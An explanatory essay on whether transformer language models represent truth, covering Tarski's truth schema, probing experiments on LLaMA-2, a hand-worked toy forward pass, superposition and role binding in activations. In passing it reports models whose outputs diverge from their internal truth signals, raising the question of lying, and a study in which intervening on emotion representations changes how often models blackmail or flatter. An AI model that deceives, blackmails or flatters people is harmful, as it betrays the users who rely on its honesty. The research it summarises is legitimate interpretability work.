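# How Transformer Language Models Represent Text as Vectors, and Whether Truth Plays Any Part in the Computation

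## What it would mean for truth to be present in a computation

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives the true sentence "The city of Paris is in France" as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones and update the numbers at every position. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. If the text stops at "The city of Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability and "Peru" a very low one. The model outputs only these probabilities, and no step in computing them is designed to check where Paris is.

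Researchers disagree about whether truth plays any part in this computation. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the sceptical case with two prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" gets the continuation "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" gets "the Shire". A reader knows that the first is a historical fact and the second comes from a novel, but the model produces words that are likely to follow in both cases. On this view, the model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", and only the people who ask the questions or who supplied the training text can see that some of its word sequences are true. Shanahan also makes the stronger claim that the mechanisms inside the model, whatever they turn out to be, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts.

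Marks and Tegmark (2023) came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Geometry of Truth* by examining activations, the vectors that a network holds partway through its computation. They took simple statements built from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and ran them through LLaMA-2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In the larger models, a boundary separated the activations for true statements from those for false ones, and the same boundary often worked for statements on other subjects. Marks and Tegmark concluded that a large enough model encodes the truth of factual statements in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

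The two positions disagree less than they seem to. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected the reading that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and so can never have beliefs. He explained that his concern is with how we use words. Talk of belief is a poor fit for a passive function from tokens to probabilities, but becomes more fitting as engineers add cameras, web search or a robot body. The remaining dispute is over whether a model's task tells us what is inside it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) call this inference a mistake because it draws a conclusion about a system's means from its goal. Evolution selects for passing on genes, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Training for prediction might work in the same way. The argument shows only that this is possible, and Herrmann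 and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing inside them that deserves to be called belief.

Much of the disagreement also depends on what "a notion of truth" means. It can mean the relation of a sentence to the world, an internal label that matches whether statements are true or false, a concept or predicate that someone applies to statements, or a speaker's aim to say what is true. A system may well have one of these without the others.

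### Sentences, the world and Tarski's schema

"The city of Paris is in France" is true because of where Paris is, and it would stay true if everybody forgot it. That is truth as a relation between a sentence and the world, and it goes back at least to Aristotle. The logician Alfred Tarski gave it its standard modern form. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, began with one example:

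> "Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

The statement "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" is not empty, because its left side is about three words of English and its right side is about snow. The quotation marks on the left turn the words into the name of a sentence. The general pattern, which logicians call the T-schema, is "X is true if and only if p", where p stands for any sentence and X for a name of that sentence. Tarski required an adequate definition of truth to imply every instance of the schema. He did not offer the schema itself as the definition, since each instance explains the truth of only one sentence.

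Tarski called the language under discussion the object language, and the language used to discuss it, which contains the word "true", the metalanguage. *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with German as the object language. "Schnee ist weiss" is a German sentence about snow. An English sentence that explains what it means is about German and belongs to the metalanguage. These terms are relative, so a logician who asks about the truth of English sentences makes English the object language and needs a further metalanguage to discuss it.

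Tarski kept the two apart because of the liar paradox. Applying the schema to the sentence "This sentence is not true" yields the contradiction that the sentence is true if and only if it is not. His remedy was to avoid any language that, like English, contains a truth predicate for its own sentences. This works for languages with an exactly specified structure, such as those of formal logic, but Tarski warned that any solution for everyday speech can only be approximate.

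The text that goes through a language model can contain both object language and metalanguage. In one experiment, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a statement such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next token. The sentence about Chicago serves as the object language, and the completion applies a truth predicate to it, but both are tokens in one sequence and pass through the same layers. The distinction between object language and metalanguage is therefore a difference in how expressions are used, not a division between parts of the model.

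A model's output needs an interpreter before it can be true or false in Tarski's sense. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with the single word "Paris". The word alone is neither true nor false. Someone must first map it to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, then compare that proposition with the world. The sceptic is therefore right that truth, as a relation between a proposition and the world, is not in the vectors. But that relation is not inside an encyclopedia or a human brain either, so its absence tells us little about language models in particular.

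### A label, a concept and an aim

A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room without having any concept of temperature. Anyone who knows the scale can read the temperature off it, but the thermometer cannot assess the statement "It is warm in here" and is not trying to inform anyone. An internal label for truth could likewise be just a feature of the activations that takes one value when the model processes a true statement and another when it processes a false one. Philosophers disagree about what makes this kind of correspondence a representation. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic accounts, the last of which appeal to the function that a state serves.

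Herrmann and Levinstein define an internal representation of truth as a mechanism that lets a model tag a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and then use the tag along with other information to determine its output. An internal state that matches the truth is therefore not enough, because the model must also use it. A thermostat is similar in that its reading both tracks the temperature and switches the boiler.

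A label can match truth only relative to someone's list of which statements count as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off activations, to separate true statements from all others. Then they changed the working definition of truth and measured how far the probe's boundary moved.

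A concept of truth involves much more than a label. People who have the concept can call a rumour true, doubt whether everything a witness said was true, and stop calling a claim true if they check and find that it isn't. Shanahan has these practices in mind when he says that a simple question-answering system cannot take full part in "the human language game of truth", because it cannot check its words against a shared world or against other speakers. One can accept this and still expect to find a label. By the T-schema, someone who asserts that Paris is in France is committed to the truth of "Paris is in France", even if they never use the word "true". Similarly, a system might register the difference between true and false statements without having a word for it.

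Shanahan illustrates the aim to say what is true with a man called Bob, who tells Alice that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. Bob understands that a person is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and speaks to inform her. Shanahan calls this communicative intent and says a simple chatbot that produces the same answer lacks it. Marks and Tegmark also leave the speaker's aim out of their definition of truth. For example, they exclude a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer about which country Paris is in and continues "Paris is in Egypt". That statement is false, and an internal label might well mark it as false, but it is what the instruction called for.

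Claims that language models lie often fail to distinguish an internal label for truth from an aim to deceive. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) noted that probes and outputs sometimes disagree about whether a statement is true, and that the probes tend to be more accurate. Some researchers had concluded from this that models "lie", but the paper asked whether the disagreement could have other causes. In principle it could, since a mismatch between a probe and an output does not establish an intention to deceive.

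### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Experiments on activations can test for an internal label far more directly than for a concept or an aim. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding when such a label is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a label can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

Investigators look inside the model because they think its behaviour reveals too little. An economist can learn what a person believes by offering bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings, and nothing suggests that it would care about money. Investigators can, however, read and change any number in the network. The pessimism about behaviour now looks somewhat dated. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening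 for kidney disease, a party game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social-science experiments. From some of a model's answers on a case, they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time; weaker models scored much lower. This is good evidence of consistency but not of truth, because a model could act consistently on a false belief, and the method does not examine the vectors.

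**Accuracy** requires that what a probe decodes be mostly right on questions the model ought to get right. True beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well, and if its tags were mostly wrong while its output was good, something else would have to explain the performance. The test must be limited to settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with whether it is raining and leaves monetary policy for later. One reading of the smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, fails the test. Marks and Tegmark plotted the model's activations for statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" along the two directions of greatest variation, and the statements clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". Position along those directions reflects wording, though a weaker truth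 signal might still lie elsewhere in the same vectors.

A probe's high score is, on its own, weak evidence that the model represents truth. In a set of uncontroversial statements, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so the probe may be detecting any of these properties.

**Coherence** requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high value, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one. Degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and rewording a statement without changing its meaning should not change its value. The method should also extend to compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that two prominent probing methods failed roughly this requirement. The model was LLaMA 30b,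 according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post about the paper. One set of probes, which Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations, scored over 80% on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60%, around the level of guessing, when the test included sentences with "not". Some extra training on negated sentences did not fix this. Coherence can be tested without knowing which statements are true. Nobody has counted the stars in the Milky Way, for example, but the degrees of belief that their number is even and that it is odd should add up to one. However, coherence alone does not show that a probe has found truth, because "true in Tolkien's novels" is about as coherent a property as "true".

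**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities can also decode beliefs about numbers. In the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, Marks and Tegmark found that statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated into true and false along opposite directions. A probe trained on one set would therefore get the other backwards, and Herrmann and Levinstein count a flipped direction as a different decoding scheme. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared a direction. Greater size may not ensure uniformity, however. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) reports that common probing methods gave no reliable, transferable direction across 16 open models.

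Uniformity is also the standard that most reflects the investigator's needs. A model that tracked truth in one way for geography and in another for arithmetic would still be tracking truth, even though it would fail this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, without having a single representation of them.

**Use** requires that the model's output depend on the representation in the way that action depends on belief. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and measuring the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along a probe's direction and scored the effect on the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete swap. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found by logistic regression (a standard way of fitting a classifier) on the number statements scored 0.07 for turning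 false into true and 0.13 for the reverse. Another direction, the difference between the average true and the average false activation for statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85 and 0.97. The probes were about equally good at sorting the test statements, so a direction can separate true from false very well and still have little effect on the model's output.

Use is hard to test beyond such simple prompts, because honest speakers and deceivers both benefit from true beliefs but say different things. Representations of things other than truth can also meet the standard of use. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four standards to representations of emotion in language models and finds the strongest support for use, since intervening on those representations changes how often models blackmail or flatter. According to the paper, accuracy has no direct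 counterpart in the case of emotion.

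## From text to vectors and back to probabilities

Any test for a truth signal reads or changes numbers somewhere between a model's input text and its output probabilities. A forward pass is one complete run from text to probabilities. It uses about half a dozen kinds of operation, all ordinary arithmetic, and most repeat in every layer. They are easiest to follow in a model small enough to work by hand, so the example here is an invented model with a single layer and vectors of three numbers. Its task is to continue the text "Paris is in".

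### Tokens and embeddings

A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed list of numbered tokens, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number. The numbers, including those for "true" and "false", are only identifiers, so two tokens with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common.

The model then looks up each number in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on interpreting activations, gives the sizes for two models. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Even the smaller table contains about 38.6 million numbers, and training sets every one of them. Single numbers in a real table rarely mean anything to a human reader. In the invented model, they do:

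| Token | Country (France +, Peru −) | City | Place name due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lima | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The truth of a sentence cannot affect the vectors at this stage. The lookup handles one token at a time, so "Paris" gets the same vector in "Paris is in France" as in "Paris is in Peru".

### Attention and word order

Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each position, the model multiplies the current vector x by three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to get a query, a key and a value:

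> q = Qx,  k = Kx,  v = Vx

How closely the query at one position matches the key at another determines how much of the second position's value the first receives. Manning's *Transformers*, a textbook chapter, compares this to a dictionary in a programming language. An ordinary dictionary returns a value only if the key matches exactly, whereas attention always returns something, based on the closest matches.

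To measure the match, the model takes the dot product of the query and the key (it multiplies corresponding numbers and adds up the results) and divides by the square root of their length, d. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight that position i gives to position j is

> wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where the sum runs over the positions m from 1 to i. The output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ.

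In the invented model, queries and keys are single numbers, so d is 1. The query is three times the "place name due" number, and the key is the "city" number. At the token "in", the query is 3, while the keys for "Paris", "is" and "in" are 1, 0 and 0. The scores are therefore 3, 0 and 0. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, "Paris" gets a weight of 20.1/22.1, or 0.91, and the other two tokens get about 0.045 each. The value is twice the "country" number, which is 2 for "Paris" and 0 for the others, so the output is 0.91 × 2 = 1.82. The model adds this to the "country" number at "in". A real layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and uses another matrix to map their combined results back to the full vector length.

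The sum stops at position i because the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with "Mike Trout plays for the", where the vector at "plays" can include information from "Mike", "Trout" and "plays" but not from "for" or "the". Because of the mask, the sentences "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Peru" produce identical vectors at every position up to and including "in", so a signal that distinguishes the true sentence from the false one could appear only at the name of the country or after it.

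The invented model ignores word order, which is a serious defect. Attention adds up the same weighted values whether the text is "Paris is in" or "is Paris in". Manning describes one remedy, which is to give each position its own vector and add it to the token's embedding. Many newer models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. Suppose the angle is 30 degrees per token and a query and a key both start out as (1, 0). Their dot product is the cosine of 30 degrees, about 0.87, if they are one token apart, and the cosine of 90 degrees, which is zero, if they are three tokens apart. The score therefore depends on distance, even though the embeddings contain no information about position. Real models rotate different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so some pairs are sensitive to short distances and others to long ones.

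### The feed-forward network and the residual sum

After attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. With the most basic choice of function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the formula is

> F(x) = B · max(0, Ax + a) + b

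Each number in the middle step is called a neuron, and the invented model has two. One computes max(0, country + place name due − 2), which at the token "in" comes to 1.82 + 1 − 2 = 0.82. The result would be zero if the text were about France but no place name was due, or if a place name was due but the text indicated no country, so the neuron responds only when both conditions are met. It adds its 0.82 to the "country" number. The other neuron does the same for Peru and stays at zero. Many researchers regard feed-forward networks as the part of a model that stores facts.

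Attention and the feed-forward network both add to the vector they started from and never replace it:

> x′ = x + attention(norm(x))
>
> x″ = x′ + F(norm(x′))

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, based their analysis of small transformers on this running total, the residual stream. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026), which follows their approach, breaks the total into its smallest parts, with each attention head and each feed-forward neuron adding its own term. If the final vector contains a truth signal, the signal must come from some of these terms, since it was not in the embeddings. At "in", the invented model's total is now (2.64, 0, 1).

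The "norm" in the formulas stands for normalization, which keeps the numbers from growing too large as layers add to them. A common version divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Most recent models normalize before each operation and once more at the end. The invented model normalizes only at the end and without the learned factors. It divides (2.64, 0, 1) by 1.63, which gives (1.62, 0, 0.61). Normalization is also part of one explanation of how training separates true statements from false ones.

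### From the last vector to the next token

The model now compares the vector at the last position with one output vector for each token on its list. The dot products are scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. If zₜ is the logit of token t, its probability is

> p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

with the sum running over every token s on the list. Let the invented model choose among just three tokens, with output vectors (2, 0, 1) for "France", (−2, 0, 1) for "Peru" and (0, 0, −1) for "and". Their logits come to 3.85, −2.63 and −0.61, so "France" gets 98.7%, "and" gets 1.1% and "Peru" gets 0.2%.

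That is the right answer, but it depends on the numbers in the tables. If the "country" number for "Paris" had been −1, the same operations would have given "Peru" a probability of 98.7%, and no step would have detected the error. Similarly, in Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a model that continues "Mike Trout plays for the" with "Angels" would give the same probabilities the day after he joined another team.

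The text a user reads also depends on chance. A program outside the network usually picks the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Before the logits are converted to probabilities, they are divided by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the invented model would produce "Peru" about once in 660 attempts, and at a temperature of 2, about once in 29. Manning gives typical defaults of 0.7 to 0.8 and recommends lower values for factual tasks. The same vector can therefore lead to a true sentence one time and a false one another time, so a false output does not by itself show that anything was wrong in the activations.

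### A loss about tokens

Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text of N + 1 tokens, t₁ to tₙ₊₁ with n = N, the next-token loss is

> L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a training document reads "Paris is in France", the invented model's loss on "France" is 0.013, because it gave that token a probability of 98.7%. If the document instead reads "Paris is in Peru", the loss on "Peru" is 6.5. Training would then raise the score of "Peru" and lower that of "France", even though "France" is correct.

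The loss formula contains tokens and probabilities but no term for whether the text is true. If 98 of every 100 documents containing "Paris is in" continue with "France" and the other two with "Peru", the loss is lowest when the model gives those words probabilities of 98% and 2%. If the proportions were reversed, the best probabilities would be reversed too. Truth can influence this kind of training only by influencing what people write. That influence is considerable, because most people who mention the location of Paris get it right.

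Developers generally then train the model on whole answers, often with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a score. *LLMs4All*, a survey of language models, reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning in training gpt-oss, a pair of open models it released in 2025. The score can depend on whether an answer is correct, for example when a program checks the result of a calculation. But the check happens outside the network and affects the matrices only through adjustments that, again, make some tokens more likely and others less likely.

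### Many properties in one vector

The invented model keeps each property in a number of its own. Real models have to record far more about a text than they have numbers in a vector, and they seem to do so by using directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a version of it in which a vector h is simply the sum of one vector for each concept that it encodes:

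> h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is represented by their sum, (2.6, 1.5). More generally, each concept vector can be multiplied by a weight for how strongly the concept is present.

If a property corresponds to a direction, a dot product with that direction measures how much of the property a vector contains, and adding more of the direction should strengthen it. Both the measurement and the strengthening have worked for some concepts. McCoy and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which researchers found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased it, after which the model kept returning to the bridge in its responses. Truth might also have a direction. A linear probe would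 search for one along which true statements score high and false statements low. The hypothesis does not guarantee that such a direction exists, because it describes the form a model's properties take without specifying which properties the model has.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Models may be able to store more properties than that by using directions that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. In a plane, for example, three arrows of length 1 can start from the same point, 120 degrees apart, and each can represent a property. If only the first property is present, the dot products with the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rule that ignores negative numbers gives the right answer. If the first two are present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same rule still works. If all three are present,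 the arrows cancel out and every dot product is zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three properties, as long as all three rarely occur together.

Directions interfere with each other much less in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a set of study notes named after the paper they discuss, gives the example of 10,000 features of which only 100 occur at a time. With random directions, the interference from 100 features would be about √100/64, or 0.16, compared with a reading of 1 for a feature that is present. If all 10,000 were present at once, the interference would be about 1.6, which is larger than the reading itself. So a reading along a truth direction, if a model has one, would also pick up a little of whatever else the text is about.

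### Who did what to whom

Adding up concept vectors loses their arrangement. "Paris is in France" is true and "France is in Paris" is false, but both contain the same words, so adding their word vectors gives the same sum. A sentence is true or false because it expresses a particular relation between particular things. A model that kept only a bag of words would lose those relations, so it would represent nothing that could be true or false.

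To represent a word together with its position, Zhang and McCoy prefer the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. It gives one vector to each word, or filler, and another to each position, or role, and binds the two by multiplication. One alternative is to treat each combination of a word and a position as a separate concept, such as "Paris as the thing located" and "Paris as the location". Zhang and McCoy object that this would require far too many concepts and would leave the two versions of Paris unrelated.

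Suppose that "Paris" is (2, 1) and "France" is (1, 3), while the role of the thing located is (1, 0) and the role of the location is (0, 1). The tensor product multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a grid. For "Paris" as the thing located, the grid's first column is (2, 1) and its second column is all zeros. For "France" as the location, the first column is all zeros and the second is (1, 3). Adding the grids and writing out the columns one after the other gives

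> "Paris is in France": (2, 1, 1, 3)
>
> "France is in Paris": (1, 3, 2, 1)

Plain addition would have given (3, 4) for both. Multiplying the grid by the vector for a role recovers the word in that role. This example is easy to read because the roles line up with the columns. With other role vectors, both words would be spread over all four numbers, but a similar multiplication would still recover them as long as no role vector is a combination of the others.

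### Do trained models bind words to roles?

Smolensky's proposal was a way to build networks. McCoy and colleagues, a group from Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft Research that includes Smolensky himself, asked whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training. Their formula for a model's vector is

> h = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where f stands for a word's vector, r for a role's, and ⊗ for the tensor product. The matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The Insider, a Russian news site, compared the method to breaking a cipher. The researchers guess how the network encodes a sentence, encode sentences in that way themselves, and substitute the results for the network's own. If the network carries on as before, the guess was good.

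Researchers first decide what the roles are, for instance the position of each item counted from both ends of a list. Then they fit the vectors f and r, together with W and b, so that the formula comes as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, they feed the formula's output into the rest of the network and count correct answers. On small networks that had learned to reverse a list of letters, the lowest score across ten separately trained copies was 99.98%. A version that gave every letter the same role did badly, as expected when order matters. That version worked well on networks that had learned to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order makes no difference. The method can therefore also detect when a network does not keep track of structure.

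The researchers then tested seven open language models, the largest being Gemma-3-27b, with 27 billion parameters. They examined the vector at the full stop, the first point where a model has information about the whole sentence. (Marks and Tegmark had also found truth information at punctuation marks.) For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", a separately trained decoder could rebuild the entire sentence from that one vector, in every model and at every layer tested. It worked equally well on the formula's version of the vector.

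A decoder that extracts the structure does not show that the language model uses it. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active for any one token (*LLMs4All*, 2025). They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three kinds of grammatical rewriting, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. At every layer, they replaced the vectors for the variable part of each problem with the formula's output. The model did almost as well as before, with the largest gap, 2.36%, in arithmetic. To get this close, they had to assume that each vector records its own token and the earlier ones, with roles suited to the task.

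The formula also allowed precise edits. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the researchers subtracted the term for "polite" as a description of the object and added the term for "polite" as a description of the subject. In 98% of such cases, the model continued as if it had read the second sentence, although the text had not changed. Moving whole relative clauses succeeded in 95.8% of cases and moving prepositional phrases in 89.2%. The average success rate across 31 types of intervention was 90.3%. Editing the vectors at a word's position was usually enough to change the word, but changing a role required edits at many positions, so the model's record of sentence structure seems to be spread across more positions than its record of the words.

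To test whether the formula had memorized each pairing of word and role separately, McCoy and colleagues left some pairings out when they fitted it. For example, a formula fitted with "scientist" only as an object had to produce the right vector for "scientist" as a subject. If the network stored each pairing as an independent unit, no method could do better than guessing which word went in which role. With three words and three roles, a guess has a one-in-six chance of being right. The formula did clearly better than guessing in almost every case, though not for gpt-oss on arithmetic.

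These are strong results, but the sentences were short and artificial, and the researchers supplied the roles. The method also describes the finished vectors without explaining how attention and the feed-forward networks produce them. The formula fits those vectors only approximately. When the decoder rebuilt complex sentences from the middle layer of gpt-oss, it was 71% accurate with the model's real vectors and 96% accurate with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the network follows the pattern imperfectly and that the formula gives a cleaner version of it.

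Binding does not require sentences with swapped roles, where the biter becomes the bitten, to have very different vectors. The two vectors for Paris and France above point in fairly similar directions (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.67, where 1 would mean the same direction), yet each determines exactly which place is in which. According to Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA no* (2026), James Fodor and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people who read 108 sentences and compared the results with the vectors of eight transformer models. The models treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than people did. This is a real difference between models and readers, but it does not mean that the models lose track of the roles.

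Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts*, used linear probes to try to read roles directly from three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. At the end of a sentence about, say, a doctor and a nurse, the probes identified who had acted on whom with 97.5 to 98.9% accuracy. For word pairs that were not in the probes' training data, accuracy fell to about 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the drop to how they set up the probes, but binding by multiplication would also make new pairs difficult. The direction that separates "the doctor helped the nurse" from its reverse depends on the difference between the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse", and that difference need not resemble the one between "driver" and "passenger".

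The study was mainly about a small part of the residual stream that a recent technique can translate directly into words. Probes that used only this part identified the roles with 57 to 59% accuracy, no better than probes that used a random part of the same size. So the technique might produce the same list of words for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", although the full vector distinguishes them. Testing whether a model represents a sentence as true therefore requires the full vector, or at least a part of it that keeps the roles.

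Even a perfect record of words and roles, however, cannot contain a general truth direction. In the formula of McCoy and colleagues, each word in its role contributes its own term to the sum. A reading of "X is in Y" along any direction is therefore also a sum, with one number for X, one for Y and a constant: a(X) + b(Y) + c. To come out positive for true statements and negative for false ones, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

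> a(Paris) + b(France) + c > 0
>
> a(Lima) + b(Peru) + c > 0
>
> a(Paris) + b(Peru) + c < 0
>
> a(Lima) + b(France) + c < 0

This is impossible, because the left sides of the first two lines have the same sum as those of the last two, and that sum cannot be both positive and negative.

The activations in which Marks and Tegmark found truth directions for statements about cities must therefore hold more than which word fills which role, such as whether the city and country match. When Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of formula to simple sentences in three language models, it accounted for upwards of 60% of the variation in the vectors, leaving up to 40% that could carry such information. The network can also compute it. A feed-forward neuron can respond to a combination of properties, like the one in the invented model that responded only when the text involved France and a place name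 was due. A neuron that responded to "Paris" together with "France" would supply the information that the sum lacks.

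## Recalling a fact and judging a statement

A language model can continue the text "The city of Paris is in", or it can answer the question "Is it true that the city of Paris is in France?" Researchers call the first task factual recall. The text supplies a subject (Paris) and a relation (being in a country), and the model has to produce the country. In the second task, the text also supplies the country, and the model has to answer "Yes" or "No" depending on whether Paris is in it.

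A person would probably answer the question by recalling where Paris is and comparing that with the country named. A transformer could do the same. The vector at "in" may favour "France" as the next token, and the causal mask keeps the word that actually follows from influencing that vector. An attention head in a later layer could then compare the prediction with that word. The loss doesn't require this, though, and a model could also learn the two tasks separately.

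### Facts stored as keys and values

The idea that feed-forward networks store facts is easier to follow if one writes their formula, F(x) = B · max(0, Ax + a) + b, neuron by neuron:

> F(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + b,  where mⱼ = max(0, kⱼ·x + aⱼ)

Here kⱼ is a row of A and vⱼ is a column of B. Each neuron compares x with its key, kⱼ, and if the match is good enough, it adds its value, vⱼ, to the residual stream. In the invented model of the previous section, the neuron for France has the key (1, 0, 1), the value (1, 0, 0) and the constant −2. Researchers compare the feed-forward network to a memory because its keys and values are fixed after training, whereas the model computes the keys and values used in attention separately for each text.

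*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the network that many newer models use, including the open model Qwen2.5-3B. Each value in it has two keys, and the product of the two matches determines how much of the value the network adds. Both versions add a value in the same way whether the fact it encodes is right or wrong.

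### Recall by addition

Early work on recall found that the first feed-forward layers look up many facts about a subject at once and add them to the vector at the subject's last token. They do this before the relation, such as "is in the country of", can have any effect. The vector at "Colosseum" may therefore contain information about both Italy and Rome, regardless of what text follows. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied what happens next in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

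Their method relies on the final vector being a sum. Apart from normalization, a component's contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the component's output with the token's output vector. An attention head's output is itself a sum over earlier positions, so Chughtai and colleagues could also split a head's contribution into the part from the subject and the part from the relation. They called it a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

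Subject heads extract the same facts about a subject regardless of the relation. When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raised the logit of "basketball". Relation heads do the opposite: they raise the logits of many countries, or many capital cities, with little regard to the subject. Mixed heads do some of both, and feed-forward layers give a further boost to many answers of the right type. A component may contribute to the right answer without favouring it over every alternative. With invented numbers, the addition might look like this:

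| Contribution to the logit of | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject, "The Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation, "is in the country of" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The subject alone would leave Italy and Rome tied at 47% each, and the relation alone would leave Italy tied with Spain. Adding the two contributions gives Italy 79%. If the subject had contributed 5 to "Rome" instead of 2, the same addition would have favoured the false sentence "The Colosseum is in the country of Rome".

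Recall can therefore produce a true sentence without any step that classifies a sentence as true. The text does not contain a complete statement until the model has produced the answer. In these experiments, the researchers judged which answers were correct, and they kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Because of that selection, the study explains successes much better than errors.

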